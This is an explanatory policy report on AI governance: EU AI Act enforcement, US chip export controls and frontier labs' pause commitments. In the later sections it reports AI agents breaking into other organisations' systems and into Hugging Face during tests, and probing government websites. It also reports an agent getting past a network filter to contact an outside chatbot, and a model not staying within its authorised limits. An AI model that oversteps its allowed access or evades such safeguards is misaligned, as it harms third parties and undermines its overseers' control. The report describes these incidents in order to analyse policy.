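Meta may have had another reason to refuse, since safety commitments are harder to keep for open-weight models such as Llama. Microsoft and Amazon had their own interest, because their cloud businesses benefit when the developers they host can serve European customers.

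Signatories can show that they comply with the Act by following the Code, and the Commission says this gives them less administrative work and more legal certainty. They also belong to a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, on how to apply the Code, so they may influence how the Commission interprets it. *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. The US government accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign.

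A company that refuses to sign the Code must still comply with the Act and prove its compliance in another way, as xAI must for transparency and copyright. In an invented example, following the Code costs a developer 4 more than the Act strictly requires. Refusing saves that 4, but the developer must spend 3 on other evidence, and its risk of a fine of 30 rises by 10 percentage points, which costs it another 3 on average. Refusing therefore costs 6 to save 4, so the developer should sign. If following the Code cost 10 extra, it should refuse.

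### Threats to withhold products

In *AI regulation*, Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold write that a company facing a strict new rule can comply, leave the market, or evade the rule by moving the regulated activity to a more lenient country while still serving the same customers. The last option is a form of regulatory arbitrage. Google, for example, scanned books in the United States, where copyright law was more favourable, and then let Europeans search them. The government can respond by applying its law to activity abroad, or it can tolerate the evasion.

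Companies can also influence the lenient country's rules by sharing some of their gains with it. Lancieri and colleagues use Ireland as an example. As technology companies brought Ireland well-paid jobs and exports, it had more reason to keep taxes low and regulation light, even though other EU countries bore some of the cost.

The AI Act limits this strategy because it covers companies that put models on the EU market, wherever they are based. Lancieri and colleagues identify one possible gap. The Act requires developers to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, but it is unclear whether that law covers training outside the EU, so a developer could gain by training its models elsewhere. Most frontier developers are already based outside the EU, so training outside it is weak evidence that they are avoiding EU copyright law.

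Lancieri and colleagues cite Apple's and Meta's decisions to withhold AI products from Europe as examples of pressure on the EU. These cases provide little evidence about the effect of the Act's rules for general-purpose models, which did not apply until August 2025. When Apple held back its Apple Intelligence features in June 2024, it blamed the Digital Markets Act, an EU competition law. A month later, Meta withheld its new multimodal models, which can process images as well as text, during a dispute over its use of Europeans' personal data for training. Meta also complained about European regulation in general, and uncertainty about several laws at once may have contributed to its decision.

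Apple brought its AI features to European iPhones in spring 2025, and Meta launched a limited version of its AI assistant in the EU that March. The delays hurt users, but neither company withdrew from the market. Meta's licences for its multimodal Llama models still barred companies based in the EU from using them directly. A restriction like this can lead European start-ups to join the foreign developer in asking for looser rules, because they lose access to a free model.

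A threat to leave altogether is harder to believe. If a developer earns 20 from European customers before paying 5 to comply with the Act, leaving would cost it 15 and its customers would go to rivals. Leaving would make sense only if compliance cost more than 20. The threat would be stronger if all the leading developers made it together, but competition law restricts such agreements.

Companies can also cite one jurisdiction to seek concessions from another, without leaving either. OpenAI did so in August 2025 when it asked California to accept the European Code in place of the state's own rules. European executives cited competition from America and China when they asked Brussels for lighter rules. In July 2025, more than 40 of them, from companies including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, called for a two-year pause in the Act's main duties, including those for general-purpose models. Mistral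 signed the Code within weeks, so it was preparing to comply even though it had asked for a delay.

The companies got part of what they wanted. The AI Omnibus, a package of amendments in force since 27 July 2026, delayed the rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring, until December 2027. Similar rules for AI in regulated products will apply from August 2028. But the Omnibus did not postpone enforcement against general-purpose models. This is nearly the opposite of what the American companies sought in 2023. For at least 16 months, the Commission can enforce safety duties against the makers of the most advanced models, while many businesses that build high-risk products on those models do not yet have to follow the high-risk rules.

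### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties for general-purpose models had applied for a year before the Commission could enforce them (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information, gain access to models for testing, order companies to reduce risks and impose fines (WSGR Data Advisor, 2026, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*). In extreme cases, it can restrict a model or remove it from the market. Models already on sale before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

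The Commission used its new powers within weeks to request information from companies. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dated the first requests to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gave 29 August. Some requests went to developers of the most advanced models and covered security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. Others went to more than 30 companies that had neither published training summaries nor joined informal talks with the AI Office. Companies can be fined for false or incomplete answers. Mätzler, whose firm represents AI developers, described the Commission's earlier approach as very cooperative.

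OpenAI and Anthropic came under particular scrutiny because their agents had broken into other organisations' systems during tests that summer. Both had voluntarily given the AI Office documents, but it found them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report described in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that the Commission later asked how many incidents there had been, whether they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed. The Commission received their replies on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages*.

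In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed people who expected formal proceedings that month or in January. The Commission confirmed only that it was assessing the replies. It had not fined either company.

Both companies had signed the whole Code, so signing evidently does not protect a developer after a serious incident, though it may still lead to a smaller fine. The investigations would also test how much the Commission can learn about companies that do most of their work outside the EU. Campaigners quoted by Uuk complained that the strictest duties depend on developers' own declarations and urged the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations. According to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), the Commission is already setting up secure facilities to test advanced models itself and has discussed the facilities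 with OpenAI and Anthropic.

A legal dispute could matter more than technical capacity. The Act exempts research and testing done before a model goes on the market, and some lawyers told reporters that it therefore doesn't cover the incidents. But the Act also requires developers in the stricter tier to assess and reduce risks that arise from developing their models, not just from selling them. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the Commission could treat the break-ins as a failure to meet that duty.

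If the lawyers are right, a developer could run dangerous tests on an unreleased model without answering to the Commission under these rules, even if it planned to sell the model in Europe later. It would not need to move anything abroad to avoid the rules. The gap resembles the one OpenAI asked California to close in SB 53's reporting rules.

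## Chip export controls as a one-sided rule

The US government imposes export controls on AI chips to hold certain foreign competitors back. The controls limit how much computing power Chinese developers can obtain, while American developers can buy as many chips as they can afford and owe no safety duty in return. The EU's AI Act, by contrast, applies to developers of every nationality, and any burden a state audit law puts on a company's rivals is a side effect.

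The stated reason for the controls is national security. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes them as part of an effort to keep Chinese companies from obtaining the computing power they need for frontier models, in both military and civilian uses. American developers benefit whatever the government's motive, so they have a commercial reason to support the controls.

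### What the controls cover

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, decides who may export advanced chips. It rates each chip by total processing performance (TPP), the chip's top speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. Companies must apply for a licence to send restricted chips to China.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) used to presume that it would refuse export license applications for advanced chips. In January 2026, its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced that presumption with case-by-case review for chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000, according to JD Supra (2026). Nvidia's H200 and AMD's similar MI325X qualify for this review, but Nvidia's newer Blackwell and Rubin chips remain off limits.

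Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions on the licences. Exports must not reduce the production capacity available to American customers. A chip maker may send China and Macau at most half as many chips as it ships to customers in the United States. Chinese buyers must screen their own customers. An independent laboratory must test the chips in the United States, where the government collects a 25% tariff on them.

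Chinese companies could also rent chips they could not buy. A 2023 rule barred exports to other countries if the chips were "for an entity" with headquarters in China, but did not specify whether this included renting out their computing power. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then became some of the largest importers of advanced AI chips, as companies built data centres there to serve Chinese customers.

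BIS restricted these rentals in a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. A supplier needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP to companies from China or certain other countries. The limit equals about 750 Nvidia H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

At the 16-bit precision common in AI training, 750 such chips running at full speed for a year would perform about 2.4 × 10^25 operations. They would need about five months for a training run of 10^25 operations, the European threshold for systemic risk, and more than four years for one of 10^26, the threshold in California's SB 53. The rule therefore lets Chinese developers rent enough computing power for smaller models, but not enough to train frontier models.

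Data centres that already provide more than the limit must obtain a licence by mid-February 2027 or risk losing access to American chips. BIS also claims that the 2023 rule already prohibited such rentals. Morrison Foerster considers this contestable. If BIS is right, operators that thought they were following the law may have been breaking it. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) adds that exporters must now keep records of how a foreign data centre checks who owns its customers.

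### The H200 from approval to halt

President Trump announced on 8 December 2025 that Nvidia could sell H200 chips to approved Chinese customers, with the US government taking 25%. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had spent months lobbying for this. Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees the Bureau of Industry and Security, said in a bureau statement that controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". Officials also worried that the earlier bans were pushing Chinese companies to develop their own chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*. They hoped that selling an older chip would slow that work without giving up the American lead.

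By May 2026 BIS had approved about 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, or 26% of the 3.4 million that companies had asked to sell. The House Foreign Affairs Committee made this public only on 19 November, in *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). The Straits Times' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026) reported approvals of 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the car maker BYD. All four are on a Pentagon list of companies it associates with China's military, and they account for about 31% of the approved chips.

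None of the approved chips had shipped by May, when the records ended. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* (2026) noted that the documents marked the orders "not shipped". In July, Kessler told the committee that shipments had begun but were very few, according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* (2026).

Beijing was also keeping the chips out. It wanted Chinese technology companies to buy domestic processors, and about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong pending permission to enter the mainland, Financial Express reported. Several large internet companies had still obtained about 10,000 each.

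For the quarter ending 25 October, Nvidia reported $2.4 billion in sales to China of licensed Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H200. If that covered all 600,000 chips in Hong Kong, each would have cost only $4,000, but such chips usually cost tens of thousands of dollars. Nvidia had probably not yet counted most of them as sales, or the Hong Kong figure is too high.

On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, announced that the company was "no longer shipping" licensed Hopper chips to China. She gave no reason, according to the Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. Beijing's import limits would have been enough to explain the halt, but Nvidia was also under pressure from Congress, and BIS had published its rental rule the day before. The halt is therefore weak evidence that Nvidia had changed its mind about selling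 to China.

### The chip provisions in the defence bill

Congress tried to restrict these sales in 2025 through the GAIN AI Act, which would have let American companies buy advanced AI chips before China could. Nvidia led a successful campaign, with White House support, to keep the measure out of that year's defence bill. Senator Jim Banks, who wrote the measure, said Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to fight it (Eastland, *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*).

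A year later Nvidia had far less influence in Congress. In October 2026 the press reported on Huang's relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, an Nvidia customer in Singapore that US officials were investigating over chip smuggling. Huang resigned in November and returned 11 days later. Lau and colleagues report that his return added momentum to a bipartisan push for new controls. On 3 December Huang told senators that he believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China, but maintained that Nvidia had obeyed the law (Mollman and Feldman 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*).

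Congressional leaders agreed to attach three bills to the defence bill for 2027:

| Bill | Main provisions | Companies most affected |
|---|---|---|
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China; limit Chinese firms' remote access to advanced chips abroad | Nvidia, AMD and foreign data centres |
| Chip Security Act | Require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad | Chip makers and their foreign customers |
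| MATCH Act | Restrict more chip-making equipment, and require permission to service restricted machines already in China | ASML of the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron of Japan |

The AI OVERWATCH Act has changed since January 2026, when a House committee approved it by 42 votes to 2. That version would have given Congress 30 days to block a licence, according to *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026). Accounts of the newer version differ. Lau and colleagues describe the November text as a permanent ban on selling the most advanced chips, while Eastland reported in December that the ban would last at least 18 months.

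As of 4 December, Congress had not passed the defence bill. Tim Scott, the last committee chairman who had to agree to the chip provisions, had done so the day before, and people familiar with the talks expected the final text within days. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the provisions had a good chance of becoming law.

A ban on Blackwell sales would not change current policy much, since Trump has repeatedly said he opposes such sales. It would mainly stop him or a later president from allowing them. The H200 is one generation older than Blackwell, so the ban as Eastland describes it would leave BIS free to license H200s.

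### Which companies gain

Nvidia argues that keeping it out of China gives the Chinese chip maker Huawei a protected home market in which to grow and improve its products. Huang repeated the argument to House members on 1 December, and The Business Times' *Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls* describes it as the strongest one against the controls. Nvidia also has a commercial interest in making this argument, because it wants to sell chips in China.

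How much Nvidia loses depends on whether it can sell the same chips elsewhere. The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026) reported that the investment bank Jefferies thought the rental rule could cut Nvidia's data centre revenue by $44–62 billion in the following year, while Kress expected no effect on total revenue because so many customers were waiting for chips. If Kress is right, Nvidia's main commercial interest in China is to stop Huawei from becoming a serious competitor. That would explain why Nvidia fought the GAIN AI Act, even though the act would have left it plenty of American buyers.

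Nvidia also changed its position on tracking. An industry group it belongs to had called chip tracking untested and possibly infeasible. But days before Huang's Senate hearing, Nvidia announced that specialist AI cloud companies outside the United States would have to install its Fleet Intelligence software, which can report where Nvidia's processors are. Huang told the senators that Nvidia now saw more clearly how China might obtain restricted technology, according to KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026). Whatever the reason for the change, complying with a tracking law would now cost Nvidia less than it would cost a chip maker that had to develop the software first.

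Anthropic has consistently supported the controls. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in a January 2025 essay, *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, that only well-enforced controls could prevent China from getting the millions of chips it would need for the most powerful AI systems. Anthropic does not sell chips, so the controls cost it no sales, and they weaken Chinese competitors. Its support is therefore no better evidence of conviction than Nvidia's opposition.

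Anthropic's own sales policy is better evidence. In September 2025 it stopped selling to companies with majority Chinese ownership, wherever they operated. An executive told the Financial Times that this would cost the company revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars, and no law required its rivals to do the same. But the policy also benefited Anthropic by making it harder for Chinese developers to use its models to train their own.

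OpenAI would also gain if Chinese developers had fewer chips, but it wants to build data centres in other countries, including the United Arab Emirates. It therefore has reason to support strict controls on China and to oppose broad limits on exports to American partners. In its March 2025 submission to the White House, it asked for an export policy that would spread American AI abroad while keeping the technology from China.

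Cloud companies compete with Chinese buyers for scarce chips. The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that Microsoft and Amazon's cloud division supported the GAIN AI Act, which would have put American buyers first. The rental rule of November 2026 restricts sales of large amounts of computing power to Chinese customers, but it also gives American cloud companies an advantage over local operators in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to those countries unless the chips are going to a qualifying company headquartered in the United States.

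| Company | Gain from controls | Cost of controls | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Little | Chinese sales; a stronger Huawei | Opposed limits on sales; now offers tracking |
| Anthropic | Weaker Chinese competitors | Little | Supports strict controls |
| OpenAI | Weaker Chinese competitors | Possible delays to foreign data centres | Supports limits on China, with wide exports elsewhere |
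| Microsoft and Amazon | More chips available; easier imports than foreign competitors | Fewer Chinese customers; more checks | Supported priority for American buyers |

Every company's position matches its commercial interest, so these positions are weak evidence of whether the controls make anyone safer. Commercial interest alone does not explain why Anthropic has campaigned harder than OpenAI, since weaker Chinese competition would help both. Anthropic may have stronger convictions, or just fewer plans that export rules could disrupt.

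### Restricting Chinese open-weight models

Some American politicians and companies want to restrict the models that Chinese developers produce as well as the chips they use. Senator Josh Hawley introduced a bill in January 2025 that would have banned imports of AI technology from China. The much narrower No Adversarial AI Act, which members of both parties introduced that June, would have barred federal agencies from using AI from China and other adversaries, with some exceptions.

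Many Chinese developers release their models as open weights, so a business can run them without paying the developer. A broad ban on these models would remove free competitors to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which could then charge more. American developers of open-weight models would gain users. Start-ups that build on Chinese models would have to switch, and cloud companies would lose some of the models they host.

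OpenAI asked for restrictions of this kind in its March 2025 submission, proposing that the United States and its closest allies ban Chinese models that violate users' privacy or create security risks. In the same document, it wanted its own cooperation with the government to be voluntary. A company that requests a ban on competitors' products while seeking light rules for its own could well be trying to raise its rivals' costs.

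The security concern may still be valid. A Chinese chatbot service can send users' data to China, and a developer could hide harmful behaviour in a model's parameters. But an American company can run a downloaded model on its own computers without sending data abroad, so the privacy argument applies more to Chinese services than to open weights. Regulators could address hidden behaviour by testing models from every country before agencies use them for sensitive work. OpenAI's response to such a rule would help show whether it mainly wants security or less competition.

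A ban would also be hard to enforce against copies that people had already downloaded. Limits on what federal agencies may use are easier to enforce, because the government controls its own purchases, but they would do less for American developers' profits.

### Have the controls slowed Chinese developers?

Chinese executives have described the controls as a serious obstacle. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, told the news outlet 36Kr in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money. After BIS issued the rental rule in November 2026, Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said it "sets everyone back in China", according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts*. Executives who want the United States to lift the controls have an incentive to complain about them, but also an incentive to assure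 investors and customers that they can manage without American chips.

The licence applications also suggest strong demand. Chip makers would probably not have asked to sell 3.4 million H200s and similar chips within six months if Chinese companies could easily get equally good ones at home. However, an application is not a firm order, and sellers may have asked for more than they expected BIS to approve.

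Smuggling and rentals have weakened the controls. The Indian Express describes a study that found numerical patterns in the published parameters of leading Chinese open-weight models. The patterns suggest that the developers trained these models on Blackwell chips, which the United States has never allowed Nvidia to sell to China. If the study is right, some of the best Chinese models are not evidence of what a developer can achieve without restricted chips.

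The study does not prove that anyone smuggled the chips. A Chinese developer could have rented Blackwells in Malaysia, which many lawyers thought was legal until BIS said otherwise. The study also does not show that the controls failed completely, because a developer that has to smuggle or rent chips probably pays more and gets fewer than one that can buy them openly.

The controls may also have helped Chinese chip makers, as Nvidia argues. Tom's Hardware reported that Chinese companies worked harder on their own AI chips after the first bans in 2022. It judged Huawei's Ascend 910C still slower than Nvidia's chips but increasingly usable. But China might have promoted its own chips anyway. When Trump allowed H200 sales, Chinese regulators considered requiring buyers to show they were also investing in domestic chips, and Beijing then held back most of the imports. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher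 at Georgetown University, told TechCrunch that China had largely refused to accept H200s even before Nvidia stopped shipping them. The Chinese government therefore also protects Huawei from competition, and that protection would remain if the American controls were lifted.

The controls have probably reduced the computing power available to Chinese developers and made it more expensive. The evidence does not show how many months this has delayed them, because nobody can observe how they would have done with unlimited chips. A developer may be able to gather enough chips for one good training run but too few to run many experiments or serve a large number of customers.

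Slower Chinese progress would not by itself make American AI safer. A developer with a longer lead has more time for testing, but the controls don't require it to do any. Fernández Domingos and Han found only weak evidence in their online race experiment that players in the lead behaved more cautiously. American developers also compete with one another, and export controls don't reduce that pressure.

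### Controls as something to trade

One argument for the controls is that the United States could offer to relax them if China agreed to shared limits on dangerous AI. The argument against them is that they make China less willing to agree to anything.

Export controls can give the United States something to offer China in a negotiation and also make China trust it less. In an invented example, a shared limit would make China lose 4 points from slower progress and gain 3 from greater safety, so China would refuse. If the United States also offered access to chips worth 2, China's gains would total 5 and it would accept. But if the controls had convinced China that the United States was using safety as an excuse to stay ahead and would probably cheat, China might value the safety gain at only 1. Its gains would then total 3 even with the chips, and it would refuse.

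In July 2026 China denounced the plan to put the three chip bills in the defence bill as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). In November its Ministry of Commerce promised unspecified countermeasures against the new export rules. But the controls did not stop the two governments from talking. Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, met in Shenzhen on the day the rental rule took effect.

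The United States gave up a control when it allowed H200 sales to China, without getting any safety measure in return. Trump allowed the sales after meeting Xi, but the published conditions covered money, American supply, testing and customer screening. None required a Chinese developer to assess the risks of its models. Beijing's reluctance to let the chips in suggests it did not value them very highly. It might value Blackwells more, but they will become less useful as a bargaining offer as Huawei's chips improve.

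The AI OVERWATCH Act would make it harder for a president to offer Blackwells. The Business Times commentary welcomes this because export control would no longer be an "executive bargaining chip". A legal ban makes it more believable that the controls will stay if China refuses a deal, but it also makes a president's promise to lift them less believable, since Congress would have to agree.

Chip sales have another drawback as a concession: the United States cannot take the chips back if China breaks the deal. It could instead license Chinese companies to rent computing power in data centres outside China and withdraw the licences after a breach. Cloud providers can also measure how much computing a customer uses for training, which would help verify a shared limit. China might reject such an offer because its developers would depend on computers that the United States could order the provider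 to switch off.

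## Promises to slow down if others do

A developer can promise to slow down regardless of what its rivals do, or only if they slow down too. The second kind of promise, a conditional commitment, requires nothing of the developer until its rivals agree. One example is the pledge in OpenAI's charter, quoted in *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025), to stop competing with and start helping any safety-conscious project that comes close to building human-level AI before OpenAI does. In 2026 several American developers discussed slowing down together, and OpenAI and Anthropic also paused some of their work without waiting for others.

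### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, contained a promise that did not depend on rivals. As the research organisation GovAI explains in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company would pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026 and replaced that promise with narrower ones. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists three situations:

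| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and clear evidence shows that no competitor will have one soon | To delay development and release until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument | To match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk, and to delay until it can |
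| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

"Highly capable" roughly means able to compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one.

These commitments do not require Anthropic to delay anything in a close race if even one rival is careless, although commercial pressure to skip precautions would be strongest then. The company wrote that it had not yet had to choose between pausing and keeping up with careless rivals, but that such a choice was likely enough to prepare for. It argued that if it paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research.

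Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons in a post announcing the change. Its tests could not clearly show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. For example, its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, but a long laboratory trial gave ambiguous results, and stronger models were available by the time such studies finished. The federal government had shifted its focus to competitiveness. One company might also be unable to implement some of the safeguards alone. The research institute RAND had concluded that security against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need government help.

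This last point is a good reason not to promise that level of security, but a weaker reason to drop the promise to pause. A company that cannot protect a model from a foreign government can still decide not to train it. Anthropic's case for dropping the pause therefore depends mainly on what its rivals would do while it paused.

*Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by the blogger thezvi, describes a list of complaints by Nathan Calvin, including that the new policy abandons Anthropic's commitment to slow or stop on its own if it cannot show that risks are under control. In April Anthropic added a sentence saying that it "would strongly consider pausing" in situations the three commitments do not cover. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* describes this as a clarification, and the added sentence does not oblige the company to do anything.

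Outsiders would also struggle to enforce the commitments. Anthropic itself judges whether it has a lead and how strong the evidence about its rivals is, and it admits it will often lack the information to do so. Outside experts review some of its risk reports, and an outside party checks about once a year whether it followed its main procedures, but the board can change the policy. California's SB 53 requires developers to follow the risk frameworks they publish, but Anthropic wrote a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for such laws, so breaking a promise in its own policy might not break the law.

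In June Anthropic went further and raised the possibility of a coordinated pause that developers could verify, which the lawyer Nicholas Felstead discussed in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026). The newsletter Tech Trenches dismissed this in *Same Song, New Ticker* as a pledge Anthropic would never have to keep, because at least one rival would always refuse. That would be true if companies could only act voluntarily, but a law could bind the rival that refused.

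### Calls to pace the frontier

On 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, employees of the leading developers published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier". It urged the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development (MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026). More than 1,200 people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Meta and other companies signed it, including senior executives (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). The programmer Simon Willison (2026) noted that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, was among them.

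In their open letter, employees of frontier AI labs asked for the means to slow down if necessary, but they could not commit their employers to doing so. OpenAI added a statement, quoted by thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the*. The company said it believed AI development might one day speed up so much that the world would need to pace it, and that it hoped to contribute to government-led work. It did not say how much acceleration would make this necessary, so nobody could later show that it had broken its word.

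Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described the companies' position as a prisoner's dilemma. As in a hypothetical market with two equal firms, each company would gain if they all took precautions but lose if it took them alone. Tools for checking compliance would help because the companies would not have to rely on each other's word.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made a more specific proposal on 12 September, three days after OpenAI called for mandatory national rules. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for slowing down. AI models had begun to help build their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement, and he feared that it could outrun people's ability to control them. He also thought that a more capable group of agents, as badly behaved as OpenAI's had been, might take over much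 of the internet within 6 to 12 months. He proposed three steps:

- Each frontier developer gives a team of outside evaluators permanent access much like an employee's. Anthropic promised to do this on its own.
- Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress. This depends on rivals and on help from governments.
- Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

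The evaluators, who might come from the testing organisation METR, would have desks, badges and company computers, according to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026). They could publish their findings without Anthropic's editorial control. The company could remove sensitive information, but not a finding just for being unfavourable.

Infobae objected that the only step Anthropic promised to take alone was to let others watch it, which is different from slowing down. That is correct, but letting others watch could make a slowdown possible. In the simulations by Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, conditional promises worked only when someone could detect and punish a breach. Embedded evaluators could detect a breach, but Amodei's proposal would still need a penalty.

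Sam Altman agreed that the industry needed to "pace the frontier" and said OpenAI would adopt the same arrangement for evaluators, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. He did not promise to slow OpenAI's research. Elon Musk endorsed the call but thought research was unlikely to slow, and suggested that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would not address Amodei's main fears, since a company can use an unreleased model to build the next one, and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test.

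Mark Zuckerberg, by contrast, implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary. In remarks reported by ETV Bharat that September, he pointed out that Meta had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns. His example shows that a company can hold back a product it considers unready, but not that it would do so for long while its rivals released theirs.

By November Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. But thezvi wrote in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had given such evaluators an employee's full access, partly to protect trade secrets. An evaluator who cannot see the training schedule or the code may be unable to tell whether a company has slowed down.

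On 30 November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) turned the proposal into principles for a federal law. They cover risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and the overall pace of frontier development. For the speed limit, he wants Congress to require developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build the next one. A qualified agency could extend the wait, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

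Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version of this rule, with an exemption for safety work. The gap between 14 and 90 days roughly indicates how much further the company would go if the law bound its rivals.

Amodei also wrote that the federal law should mainly set a minimum that states can exceed, and that complying with it should not protect developers from lawsuits. Anthropic would therefore accept new duties without the liability shield that Dean Ball offered in exchange. However, thezvi reported that a draft bill Anthropic had earlier given Congress would have overridden significant parts of state law. Either Anthropic has since changed its position, or Amodei's essay describes it more generously than the draft did.

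Amodei still calls a complete pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. thezvi wants him to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included everyone. Without an answer, it is unclear whether he opposes a pause mainly because rivals might continue or would reject one even if they stopped.

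### Pauses that did not wait for rivals

OpenAI interrupted its work several times in 2026. Axios reported in July that Altman said the attack on Hugging Face had forced the company to pause training. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) described a two-week pause in the training that prepared its latest models for release. The company also delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward) until 28 August.

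In September OpenAI announced a broader pause on other training, testing and operation of its most capable models whenever they could use outside tools. The Press Trust of India traced the pause to an agent that got past a network filter during training on 20 September and contacted an outside chatbot, but the Associated Press linked it to agents that had probed US government websites during the summer. Days later, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

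Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) said the company had halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. Its models had got into other organisations' systems during tests. According to Infobae, Amodei later attributed these incidents partly to poor filtering of broken training environments, so the pause addressed a likely cause.

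Each of these pauses followed the company's own accidents or failed tests, and none seems to have been a response to a rival slowing down. Legal risk may have contributed, since a company whose agents break into other people's computers can expect lawsuits and investigations. But the European Commission's power to order developers to reduce risks cannot have been the immediate cause of OpenAI's first pause, which began before the Commission gained that power on 2 August.

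The games described earlier help explain why these companies did not wait for others. In the invented market, an accident hurts both firms equally, but a company whose own agents cause trouble bears much more of the damage, so it has a stronger reason to fix the problem alone. That reason disappears once it has fixed the problem. A company that slowed down alone for longer, to study dangers that all developers share, would still be at a disadvantage.

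Anthropic's next delay is better evidence that the company is willing to give something up. It moved the start of its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Amodei said that no incident had prompted this and that Anthropic wanted to improve the model's security and alignment. Freedom Bunker reported that he called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic's lead were three months, the delay could use up half of it.

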